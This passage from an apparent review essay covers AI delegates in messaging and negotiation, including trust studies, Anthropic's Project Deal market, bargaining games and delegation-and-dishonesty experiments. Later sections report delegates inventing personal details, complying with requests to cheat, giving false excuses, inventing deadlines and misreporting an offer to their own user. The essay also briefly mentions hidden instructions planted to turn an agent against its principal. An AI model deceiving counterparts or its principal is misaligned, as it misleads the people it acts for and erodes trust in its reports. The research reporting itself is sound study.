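| A mixture | Avatar | 0.42 | 0.53 | 57.7% | 53.4% |

Trust in avatars fell in both experiments, but much further in the mixture, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Retouching reduced trust slightly, and only in the mixture. Confidence also fell only in the mixture. An earlier study of Airbnb hosts by Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in text. Participants mistrusted hosts whose profiles seemed AI-written only when they thought some profiles were written by people and others by AI. People may mind an avatar less when everyone has one, because using it no longer looks like a choice to hide.

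Participants believed about the same share of speakers and judged them about as accurately, with no detectable change in either. Accuracy had little room to fall, though, because it was already close to the 50% expected from guessing. The experiments could also detect only changes of 3 to 5 percentage points, not of 1 or 2. People judging avatars said they relied less on eye contact and more on the voice and the consistency of the story, and they were about as accurate. This suggests that seeing a stranger's face never helped much in deciding whether to believe them, but it is weaker evidence about colleagues whose habits one knows.

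Some of the distrust may have had little to do with AI. One participant wrote that people who use avatars "hide behind anonymity", an objection that would apply equally to a hand-drawn cartoon.

### Why ratings and behaviour come apart

People who believed that AI had written Alex's email rated Alex much lower, but readers in Purcell and colleagues' trust game hardly changed how much money they sent. Having their own money at stake cannot alone explain the difference, because those readers also rated AI-assisted writers no lower.

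The messages also differed. AI had written all of Alex's email, which in one version thanked a close friend. In the trust game, writers only had access to AI suggestions, and readers knew that every message was a request for money. Sahebi and colleagues likewise found no detectable loss of trust when AI only helped with a work email. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, also reports that people reacted mostly negatively to imagined messages, while results were more mixed when people used AI in real time.

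Stakes can still matter, because ratings and payments measure different things. Someone may think that a person who delegates a thank-you note is lazy and still expect that person to return $5. In the video experiments, participants could earn $2 by spotting lies, while nothing depended on their trust ratings. They said they trusted avatars less but judged them truthful about as often. Navajas Fernández and colleagues explain this as a difference between trusting a person and believing a statement. The bonus may also have made participants set aside a dislike they would otherwise have acted on. None of these sums were large, and people who would risk a dollar on an AI-assisted stranger might not risk something more valuable.

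Whether recipients know about the AI seems to matter more. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, readers who had no reason to think of AI sent more money to people who used it. Similarly, people who did not know whether their partner had smart replies liked partners who used them. Trust barely changed when everyone knew that AI might be involved, as in the games run by Purcell and by Bogliacino. The large losses of trust appear when people learn that AI wrote everything. These studies also differ in other ways, including the task and the age of the AI. But if knowledge explains the pattern, using AI secretly should help less as readers become more suspicious. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes a related result for games in which AI also makes the decisions.

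A single encounter also leaves out most of what people use to decide whom to trust. After ten rounds with Leo, Maya would judge him by what he had returned and might stop reading his messages. AI could matter less in a long relationship for the same reason. But discovering its use could also do more damage, since a friend who learns about the assistant after two years may start to doubt all the earlier messages.

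There is little evidence either way. About half of the people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* said that AI helped them manage their relationships, often by showing them a parent's or partner's side of a quarrel, and they tended to use it less over time. Others saw little effect. One doubted that AI had improved the relationship but said that "at least it hasn't made it worse". These are the AI users' own views, and their parents and partners might have answered differently. Hohenstein and colleagues cite earlier work in which people whose conversation went badly put some of the blame on the AI instead of the other person, so AI might even protect a relationship in this respect.

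### When both people have an assistant

All of these experiments used AI in one message or one channel, and people did the rest of the communicating themselves. No published experiment appears to have measured how much two people trusted each other after assistants represented them both.

Some of Hohenstein and colleagues' pairs came closest to having AI write for both sides, since both partners had smart replies, but people still typed most of the messages. The researchers also excluded six pairs who had mainly tapped suggestions, because they had not had a meaningful conversation. That was sensible for their purposes, but those pairs were the closest in the study to a machine-to-machine exchange. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which AI agents negotiated for both sides. The ratings of how satisfying it was to deal with the other side came mostly from the agents,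 so they are not evidence of trust between people. Researchers have also designed a trust game in which AI can rephrase the second player's message, help the first player interpret it, or do both, but the players would still make the decisions themselves.

To test properly how delegates affect trust, researchers could have two strangers' assistants agree on how to divide shared work, then have the strangers play a trust game without AI. One comparison group would negotiate the same division in person, and another would have no contact before the game. Talking usually builds some trust, so the pairs who negotiated in person would probably trust each other more than the pairs who used delegates. The comparison with the no-contact group would be more informative. If pairs with delegates trusted each other only as much as pairs with no contact, the exchange between their assistants would have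 failed to build trust. It would have done harm only if they trusted each other less than that.

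## Project Deal: sixty-nine people represented by AI in one market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) describes a market in which 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office bought and sold their unwanted belongings among themselves in December 2025. Each employee had an AI delegate built on Claude, Anthropic's own model, and the delegates advertised the items, haggled and closed every deal. The employees then had to hand over the actual goods.

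### From the interview to the party

Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes. It asked what they wanted to sell and what they might buy, at what prices, and how their delegate should behave. The answers shaped a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. Everyone had $100 to spend and afterwards received a gift card for that amount, plus what they had earned and minus what they had spent.

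The market ran on Slack, which the company uses for messaging. Software gave the delegates turns in random order, and on each turn a delegate could post an item, make an offer or accept one. They negotiated in ordinary English with no fixed procedure. Once trading began, delegates could not consult their principals, who could not step in either. Anthropic says it doesn't think agents should work this way in the real world.

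The company ran four separate markets with the same people and the same interviews. Only one could be real, because people could sell each item only once, but the prospect of a real exchange gave them a reason to list things they meant to sell at prices they would accept. In the real market and one of the others, every delegate used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the two mixed markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Because the models were assigned at random, the researchers could compare how the same person or item fared with each one. Running two markets of each kind reduced the risk that a chance result in one would mislead them.

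Participants didn't know that the models differed. They answered a survey about the results of all four markets before learning which one counted, and then exchanged their goods at a party. In the real market, the delegates made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, totaling just over $4,000.

### What the stronger model was worth

The last column of the table gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

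| Outcome | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more | 0.1% |
| Likelihood that a listed item sold | 7 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |

Participants averaged between five and six deals each across the four markets, counting both purchases and sales, so two more deals is a large difference. The price differences are also large relative to typical prices. The median price was $12 and the average was $20.05, so sellers with the stronger model gained about 13 percent of the average price, and buyers with it saved about 12 percent.

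Some of that advantage may come from finding better deals rather than from better haggling, though the principal would benefit either way. Delegates chose which deals to pursue, and Anthropic notes that the estimates would be too high if Opus was better at finding promising opportunities, such as an especially keen buyer.

The sale of a broken folding bicycle shows how two delegates reached a price. The delegate for its owner, Celine, asked for about $75. The buyer, Rowan, had told Claude in the interview to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. Rowan's delegate had already announced that it had up to $100 for the right bike, which a careful buyer would not reveal. It then pointed out that the tyres and latch needed work and offered $55. Celine's delegate suggested splitting the difference, and they settled on $65. Both delegates used Opus. When Haiku represented Celine, Rowan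 got the bicycle for $38.

A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $35 when Haiku did. Most of the $30 gap was already there in the asking prices. Opus asked for $60, and several interested buyers bid the price up. Haiku asked for $40, and a buyer talked it down.

The $27 gap for the bicycle is ten times the average advantage for sellers, so it is not typical. Celine's extra $27 came from Rowan, and the average gains also came from the other party to the sale. If a buyer and a seller both switched from Haiku to Opus, the estimates imply that the price would rise by only 23 cents. Much of the reason to want a stronger model is therefore that the other side might have one.

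There is little sign here that the extra deals were a gain for everyone. The four markets produced 782 deals, or about 196 each, while the real one produced 186, even though everyone in it had the stronger model. In the mixed markets, people with Opus may have made some of their extra deals at the expense of people with Haiku.

### Losing money without noticing

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06, both almost exactly at the midpoint of 4. People were slightly more satisfied with deals made by Opus, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic concludes that people with worse agents might not realise they are worse off.

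The survey only weakly supports this conclusion. Of the 28 participants who ranked their results and had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. A standard test would have detected a difference only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so some people may have noticed that they had done better with Opus. A quarter of all participants also didn't finish the survey.

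Still, it would be surprising if many people had noticed. Celine might be pleased to get $38 for a broken bicycle unless she knew she could have had $65. Someone comparing two sets of purchases probably also cares more about whether they wanted the items than about paying $2.45 more for one of them. Participants in Project Deal could at least compare the results of four parallel markets, while ordinary customers would see only one result.

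Assistants could leave trust between colleagues intact even while some regularly lose money to others, because people can't resent a disadvantage they don't know about. In Project Deal, chance decided who had the weaker model, and none of the weaker model's deals took effect. In other markets, the stronger model would probably go to whoever could pay for it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) warns that markets run by agents could worsen inequality.

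### Asking a delegate to be nice

One participant, Mark, told Claude that he would be trading with coworkers and that it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". Another, Brian, wanted his delegate to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and pick out the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining, to find out whether such requests mattered.

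Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that came from the asking prices they had given in the interview, which were about $26 higher on average. After the researchers adjusted for this, the difference was around $1 and could be chance. Aggressive sellers were not detectably more likely to sell an item, and aggressive buyers did not pay less. The delegates did not ignore their instructions in general. Rowan's, for example, stayed in character as a cowboy even when selling a toy dog.

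These results are weaker than the ones about models, because participants chose their own instructions and people who ask for toughness may differ in other ways. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled follow-up in which employees in six offices each gave away a book and sent a delegate to find them another. The researchers then repeated the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again mattered more than the instructions, but the instructions seem to have had some effect. According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, delegates told to be tough did slightly better, while some of the more cooperative ones deliberately accepted books that their employees had ranked lower so that everyone would get one.

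When people haggle for themselves, others can learn about them from how they behave. If Mark let a colleague have a lamp for $5 when he could have got $10, the colleague would learn that Mark cared about something other than money, because he had given up $5. A delegate that writes warm messages but charges as much as Brian's gives the colleague no such evidence. Mark wanted people to think well of him, which is a different aim from getting a good price, and the survey results Anthropic published do not cover whether they did.

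Brian may benefit from the same separation. A low first offer might annoy a coworker if Brian made it in person, but when the software makes it, he can say so. People already hire lawyers partly to keep a dispute from becoming personal, and lawyers have professional rules about how far they may go for a client. That may be why Anthropic has been consulting law firms. According to *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), an agent should be loyal to its client without running over the other side.

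In the book market, people represented by cooperative delegates got books they liked less. But a person who asks in advance for a cooperative delegate is choosing a general policy. The colleague who gets the better book still benefits, though the person who chose the policy may never have thought about them.

Rowan's cowboy persona suggests that an AI's style can still sometimes express the person it represents. Claude would not have talked like a cowboy unless somebody had asked it to, so colleagues could recognise the joke as Rowan's. A request to be nice is harder to recognise, because Claude might have been polite anyway.

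### A snowboard, a dog and a chair

Although the experiment replaced conversations between colleagues, it also brought them together to exchange their goods. Many said they had enjoyed it, and most would do it again. One participant, Mikaela, had told her delegate to buy itself a present for under $5. It chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3, which the staff now keep in the office on Claude's behalf. Forty-six percent of participants said they would pay for such a service. That is encouraging given how limited the delegates were, but the question was hypothetical and the respondents work for an AI company.

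Another participant learned at the party that Claude had bought him the exact snowboard he already owned. Anthropic finds it uncanny that Claude understood his taste so well, but Claude evidently didn't know that he already had one. If two people had discussed the snowboard, this would almost certainly have come up.

One problem is that a delegate can learn only a little about a person in a few minutes. In Project Swap, participants ranked ten books, and their delegates tried to predict the ranking from a five-minute chat. The delegates correctly predicted which of two books the person preferred in 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Anthropic concludes that this lack of information limited the market more than poor trading did. A longer interview would help, but it would use up some of the time a delegate is supposed to save.

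One employee's delegate offered a colleague a free day with her dog, and another delegate accepted after a long discussion. At one point it excused a slow reply by saying that life had been busy since it moved to a new place, and it mentioned a "conversation-starting chair" there. It had invented these details. Anthropic suspects that Claude was acting like a person chatting online and had lost track of its role as an employee's representative.

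Nobody suffered from this, and the two colleagues met for the outing with the dog. But coworkers get to know each other through mentions of a move or an odd piece of furniture. If the dog's owner had read the exchange, she might have started the day by asking about a home that didn't exist. An invented move would matter more in a message to a landlord or an insurer, who could hold the principal to it. Telling recipients that AI wrote the message would make them more cautious, but it wouldn't help them identify the false details.

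The shortened and relayed messages discussed earlier mostly lost information, which a principal could restore by reading the draft. In Project Deal, no principal read anything until trading was over. This may become normal. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects that no person will ever see most exchanges between different people's agents.

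### Deals too small to haggle over

Economists have a good reason to want such markets despite these mistakes. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) starts from Ronald Coase's idea that transaction costs, such as the work of finding a buyer and agreeing on a price, shape how people organise economic life. Agents could do much of that work cheaply, which would make it worth attempting things that people don't attempt now.

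Suppose someone would sell a desk lamp for as little as $6, and a colleague would pay up to $16 for it. A sale at $11 would leave each of them $5 better off. But if advertising, answering questions and haggling took each of them 20 minutes, and they valued their time at $18 an hour, each would spend $6 worth of time to gain $5, so the sale wouldn't happen. If AI delegates do the work, and one short interview covers everything a person wants to buy or sell, the sale becomes worthwhile.

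If the buyer in this example had been represented by Haiku, the weaker model, and paid $2.45 more, the price would have been $13.45. The buyer would have lost about half of the $5 gain but still been $2.55 better off than without the lamp. People with Haiku may therefore have been right to feel satisfied with their deals, even though others did better.

Agents can also bargain more patiently. A person usually wants to finish a negotiation, while an agent is limited mainly by the cost of computing. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026 while handling many other negotiations. They also hope that agents could give someone who buys a home once a decade the bargaining power of someone who does it constantly. But in Project Deal, how much power a person got depended on the model representing them. Software is cheap to copy,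 which should keep good agents affordable, but if an agent performs better with more computing power, the best representation could still cost more when more is at stake.

Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether agents will make people better off overall. Agents could overwhelm landlords with enquiries, as AI has overwhelmed some employers with applications, and firms may respond to clever agents by making their prices harder to compare. Agents may also fail to understand the people they represent, because people cannot spell out all their preferences and agents misread some of what they are told or make things up. The snowboard looks like an example of the first problem, and the chair is certainly an example of the second. The economists expect selling a house to be easier to delegate than buying one, because a seller mainly cares about price and speed while a buyer may care about dozens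 of things.

People enjoy some of the effort that agents would remove. In slides presenting the paper, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) list a counterargument from the novelist Kurt Vonnegut, who wrote about going out to buy a single envelope because he liked the people and sights along the way. On this view, the trip is part of what the shopper wants. Project Deal kept a version of the trip, since people still had to meet to exchange their goods, which they would not have had to do if the market had used couriers.

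### A friendly market

Project Deal had no comparison group of people trading for themselves, so it did not test whether delegates create deals that people would otherwise miss. If 69 colleagues had put their belongings on tables at a party, with $100 each to spend, they might also have made 186 deals, or they might have made fewer and taken a whole afternoon. Running both kinds of market with similar groups would show how many extra deals delegates make possible, and a survey some weeks later could measure how well the traders had got to know each other.

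Conditions were also unusually favourable. The participants were volunteers who were comfortable letting AI act for them, and they were spending money their employer had given them. They worked for the same company, so a seller who misdescribed a bicycle would meet the buyer again. Shahidi and colleagues point out that other markets will need systems to verify identity and reputation before strangers' agents can safely negotiate small purchases.

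Anthropic designed the market and supplied every agent in it. Shahidi and colleagues call an agent supplied by a market's operator a "bowling-shoe" agent, because customers borrow it for the occasion, and warn that it may steer people towards what suits the operator. Anthropic had no obvious reason to do that with its employees' old furniture, but it sells Claude and benefits from a finding that the stronger model gets better deals. It also published the incidents involving the snowboard and the invented chair, which are less favourable to it.

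Anthropic acknowledges that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Businesses would have more to gain than the participants did from writing listings designed to attract agents, or from hiding instructions in a message to make the other side's agent act against its principal. The experiment also could not establish how honestly delegates bargain when lying would get a better deal. Controlled experiments can test this by fixing in advance what a deal is worth to each side.

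## Bargaining through an AI delegate: earnings, fairness and honesty

Project Deal offered people only one kind of help, a delegate. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) used a bargaining game with coloured chips to compare a delegate with two kinds of AI help that leave the decision to the person.

### An adviser, a coach and a delegate

The 243 participants played online in groups of three. Each colour of chip had a different value for each player, and players knew only their own values. On each turn one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the software picked one at random to make the trade. The game ended after nine turns, and players earned a bonus for increasing the total value of their chips.

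Suppose a red chip is worth 10 cents to Maya and 30 cents to Leo, while a green chip is worth 40 cents to Maya and 20 cents to Leo. If Maya swaps three red chips for three of Leo's green ones, she gains 90 cents and he gains 30. If she gives six red for four green, they each gain a dollar. People playing this game tend to propose small, even swaps like the first one, which look fair but earn the players less than they could get.

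Each group played three games in random order, one with each kind of help. The adviser recommended a move, which the player could change or ignore. The coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The delegate moved for the player, who could not veto the move. All three ran on the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players chose on every turn whether to use the help, and nobody could see whether the others had used it.

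| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose it for another game | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Offers made with the AI's help | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Group's gain compared with groups without AI | +0.6 points | +2.6 points | +8.4 points |
| Earnings of non-users compared with people in groups without AI | −9% | +7% | +22% |

The third row measures how much of the largest possible gain a group achieved. Groups without AI, which came from an earlier study, achieved 54 percent. Only the delegate seems to have improved on this by much, and even its 8.4-point improvement is uncertain. If the delegate had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time, or 10 percent after correcting for the three comparisons.

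People who preferred the adviser often said that it left them in control. Their preference was reasonable, because the researchers had deliberately not told participants that the AI played better than most people. Those who chose the delegate wanted less to think about, and one wrote, "I prefer that someone else make the decision." Another 21 percent wanted no AI at all.

Zhu and colleagues think the delegate did best because players limited the benefit of the adviser and the coach. Players changed 29 percent of the offers they requested from the adviser, and lowered them more often than they raised them. After hearing from the coach, they changed their own offers only 31 percent of the time.

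The results of individual trades fit this explanation poorly. When other players accepted an AI-assisted offer, the trade created almost as much value in adviser games (3.20 on average) as in delegate games (3.29), so the players' edits did little damage. The larger difference was in offers people made entirely by themselves, which created 2.68 in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games. Perhaps skilled players who wanted to stay in control took the adviser's help but turned down the delegate. That cannot explain why the same groups did better overall with a delegate, if they really did. Time pressure may be part of the reason, since the AI took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn, leaving players with an adviser or coach less time to think.

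Players who made all their own offers in delegate games earned 22 percent more than people in groups without AI, and slightly more than the players who used the delegate. This gives some reassurance that people who negotiate for themselves won't lose out when others use delegates. But the difference could be due to chance, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that better bargainers were more likely to make all their own offers. They also warn that the benefit might disappear if players knew that an AI was making some of the offers.

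### What it costs to be taken for an AI

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) tested how people treat a player they believe to be an AI. They had 2,234 Americans play ten rounds of a bargaining game in groups of three, with each group dividing 12 points per round. Any two players could agree on a division and leave the third with nothing, or all three could agree. The points lost value steadily over two minutes, so haggling cost everyone money.

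The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but every player was human, and players did not know which label their opponents saw for them. The researchers assigned the labels without regard to how anyone played, so differences in earnings between players labelled "Human" and "AI" come from how other people treated them.

| In groups with both labels | Labelled "Human" | Labelled "AI" |
|---|---|---|
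| Average earnings per round | £0.88 | £0.73 |
| Rounds in which the player was part of the deal | 88% | 84% |
| Average earnings when part of the deal | £1.00 | £0.87 |
| Points in a first offer from a "Human" player facing one of each | 3.3 | 2.4 |

The "AI" players earned about 18 percent less. Roughly 71 percent of the gap came from worse terms, and the rest came from being excluded from deals. "AI" players received less even when all three players agreed. Checking only whether a delegate's principal got a deal would therefore miss most of the loss.

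The gap was similar whether participants thought the AI players were independent (£0.16 per round) or acting for people who had delegated their decisions (£0.15). The data cannot rule out a modest benefit from representing a person, but they show no clear sign of one.

A delegate that others recognise as an AI would therefore have to bargain about a fifth better than its principal to make up for the label. Zhu and colleagues estimate that access to a delegate raised a player's earnings by about 16 percent in a game where nobody could see the AI. The two games are too different for a proper comparison, but they suggest that a delegate's advantage could depend on concealing that it is an AI. The EU's disclosure rules for delegates may prevent this.

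The penalty should matter less in a market like Project Deal, where everyone has a delegate. When all three players in a group were labelled "AI", they earned £0.77 per round, compared with £0.81 in all-"Human" groups. This is only a rough guide, because each "AI" player presumably thought they were the only human in the group.

How the delegate behaves may also help. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that people cooperated with language-model agents as they would with humans if the agents were fair, but not if they were selfish or altruistic. However, the "AI" players in Godazgar and colleagues' study were really people and behaved like people, yet ten rounds with the same partners did not noticeably shrink the gap. Those players could communicate only by making and accepting proposals, so a delegate that can explain itself might do better.

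### Fairer decisions in advance

Using a delegate could also change how the principal treats other people. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, found that people who gave their decisions to a software agent in advance were fairer. Before language models, researchers had expected people to become more selfish, as they often do when they act through a human intermediary.

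The study used two games in which one player proposes how to split 20 lottery tickets. In the ultimatum game, if the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. In the impunity game, a player who rejects the offer gets nothing but the proposer keeps their share, so the proposer has no selfish reason to be generous. Across both games, people who instructed an agent offered 7.2 tickets on average, while those who played directly offered 6.4. The difference is small, and chance alone would produce one at least this large about 4 percent of the time. People also offered less to another person's agent (6.3 tickets) than to another person (7.3), much as in Godazgar and colleagues' experiment.

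In a second experiment, participants received an offer of only two or three tickets. They accepted 62 percent of the time when they played directly. When they had told an agent in advance which offers to accept, the agent accepted 39 percent of the time.

A third experiment suggests that people refused more unfair offers because they decided in advance, not because they used an agent. One group filled in the same list of acceptable offers without an agent. They accepted 46 percent of the unfair offers, compared with 45 percent for people who used an agent and 60 percent for people who decided on the spot. A person who has to consider every possible offer needs a rule, and refusing anything very unequal is an obvious one. When an actual offer of two tickets arrives, it is easier to think that two are better than none.

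In the last experiment, 96 people tried to sell mobile phones to a buyer who made stingy offers and hardly conceded. Those who had trained an agent with example decisions reached a deal 23 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for those who negotiated directly. The people who had trained an agent also demanded more in their last offer, 484 points out of a possible 760 compared with 307.

De Melo and colleagues interpret all four experiments as showing more concern for fairness. The phone sale could equally show that people are more stubborn when they decide in advance. Refusing a bad offer also protects a person's own share, and more of the negotiations ended with both sides getting nothing. The larger offers in the first experiment are better evidence of concern for others, because they cost the person who made them.

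Later experiments support that finding. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) describes work by the same researchers with 1,225 volunteers, who programmed self-driving cars to cooperate more than they did when driving in a computer simulation. The research paper, *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, attributes this to selfish short-term rewards becoming less noticeable. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), groups facing a shared risk also cooperated more and succeeded more often when agents played for them. Participants had wrongly expected the agents to contribute less than people.

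### More cheating with a vague goal

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite. Participants saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each result. They earned one cent for a reported 1 and up to six cents for a reported 6, so they could earn more by lying.

Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a simple program and were assigned one of three ways to instruct it. One group wrote a rule for what the program should report for each number from 1 to 6. Another chose whether the program would learn from example reports that were honest, partly dishonest or all sixes. The third group set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

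| How people reported | Fully honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| Through explicit rules | about 75% |
| Through a choice of examples | about 50% |
| Through a goal on the dial | about 15% |

The results were nearly the same when people could choose whether to delegate, which about half did. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, compares delegation to a buffer that lowers people's sense of moral accountability. People who turn a dial towards profit don't have to tell the machine to lie, and perhaps don't have to admit to themselves that they have asked it to.

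The figure for the dial probably exaggerates how many people wanted to cheat. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so people who picked a position without thinking would have been honest only 14 percent of the time. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern in the reported numbers, but the dial could only raise those numbers, so careless choices would have raised the average too. The difference between reporting in person and writing explicit rules does not have this problem, because people rarely fill in a dishonest table by accident.

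The researchers also had 390 participants write instructions in ordinary language, as users of current assistants do. About a quarter of the participants' instructions asked for some cheating, by their own account, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. Participants asked for no more cheating from an AI than from a human agent. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, people asked for slightly more cheating from the AI.

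Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of requests for complete dishonesty, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models carried out about 95 percent in the die task and about 60 percent in the tax task. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current assistants. The experiment still points to a protection against dishonesty that people may lose when they replace a human agent with an AI. A human employee can refuse to lie, so someone who expects a refusal may never ask.

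### How instructions could explain both results

De Melo's participants had to state their choices explicitly. They entered the number of tickets to offer, or marked "accept" or "reject" beside each possible offer. Anyone who wanted to keep 18 of the 20 tickets had to type a 2. People who wrote rules for the die also had to spell out the lie by telling the program to report a 6 when the roll was a 1, and most would not do it. The dial let people get the same result without giving that instruction.

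But explicitness cannot be the whole explanation. People who wrote rules for the die were still less honest than people who reported for themselves, whereas de Melo's participants became fairer when they wrote instructions. The difference between the tasks probably accounts for some of this. Someone who sees a 3 can type a 3 without thinking, so a person reporting for themselves has to make an effort to lie. Someone filling in a blank table has to decide what the program should report, which makes lying one of the options. The ultimatum game has no such honest default. It also has another player who gets less when the proposer takes more, while cheating on the die cost only the researchers money. A good test would be to have people play the ultimatum game by setting a dial that runs from "be fair" to "maximise my share".

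Instructions to real delegates fall between these extremes. "Offer $55 and go no higher than $65" is close to a rule, and "get me the best price you can" is close to the dial. The second instruction is easier to say and leaves the delegate to decide what to tell the other side.

Gratch, who worked on the earlier experiments, later warned with Fast in *The power to harm* (2022) that people can tell an assistant how to do a task as well as what to do, and so dictate the ethical values it follows. *How AI Will Change the Workplace* (2023), from the same institute as the driving study, argues that colleagues who deal with each other through assistants become more self-interested, because they no longer form bonds or call out each other's bad behaviour. This is compatible with the earlier results, because those came from single encounters between strangers who had no such bonds.

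### Delegates that mislead on their own

A delegate may deceive people without its principal wanting it to if its instructions are vague enough. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a workplace in which four employees' agents had to divide up tasks. Alice and Carol had each told a colleague in confidence that they avoided Bob because he had harassed them, but one of them had to work with him. Their agents could read these private messages. Alice told her agent only to handle the planning without waiting for her approval.

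Another agent chaired the discussion and kept asking for reasons. Alice's agent could reveal her secret, invent a different reason, decline to give one, or accept the task with Bob. The researchers ran this with seven models that anyone can download, which gave 140 agents in Alice's or Carol's position. Of these, 135 tried to avoid Bob, and 107 of the 135 gave false or misleading reasons. Some claimed, for example, that Alice was particularly suited to the other task, although she had told a friend that she was unprepared for it.

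Many people would forgive Alice for making an excuse, and she might prefer that her agent lie rather than reveal the harassment. But she didn't make that choice, and if a colleague checks the excuse, she, not the agent, will seem dishonest. The agents also disclosed that she wanted to avoid Bob in 71 percent of cases when they had no instruction about confidentiality, 29 percent with a general instruction and 1 percent with a strong, specific one. Most of the discussions ended without a valid division of the work because neither agent would give in.

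The researchers designed the situation to be difficult and had a language model judge which statements were deceptive, so the results do not show how often delegates lie in ordinary use. But they show that explicit instructions can help, at least with secrets. Alice, for example, could have told her agent to say only that she had a private reason.

Another possible solution is to keep the principal involved. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that bargained from a written description with agents that could consult a user during the negotiation and needed the user's consent to a deal. A language model played the user. Across 11,200 negotiations, agents with a user earned 13.7 percent more on average. Most of the increase came from games about a single price or sum, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Agents with a user showed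 no clear gain in two games where players could trade items they valued differently.

Agents with a user also treated the other side worse. They made false claims, invented deadlines or offered things outside the scope of the deal about twice as often as agents without a user. This behaviour did not explain their higher earnings. When the user sent only messages such as "I'll leave it to you", the extra earnings disappeared but the behaviour continued. In 14 percent of games the agents also misled or pressured their own user. One told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48.

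These users could not see what the agents wrote to each other, so they could not catch false claims. A product could show users the whole exchange. Many would not read it, but those who did could correct a lie before the other person relied on it.

### Dealing with the same person again

*Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites research in which people who felt good about one negotiation got better economic results in the next. Other research found that satisfaction can also make people overconfident. The finding about better results comes from people who negotiated for themselves, and the paper describes the evidence on how people respond to AI negotiators as mixed.

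No published study appears to have asked people whether they would deal with someone again after their AI delegates had reached an agreement. Most participants in Project Deal said they would take part again, but they were judging the market rather than a particular colleague. In Köbis and colleagues' last two studies, 74 percent of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time. They were also judging delegation rather than another person, and the task was small and had nobody on the other side.

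People learn little about each other when delegates bargain for them, so even those satisfied with a deal might have little reason to return to the same partner. Researchers could test this by offering people a second deal and letting them choose between the same partner and a stranger. If people who had bargained in person returned to their partner more often than people who had used delegates, then using delegates would have a drawback that the price of the first deal does not reflect.
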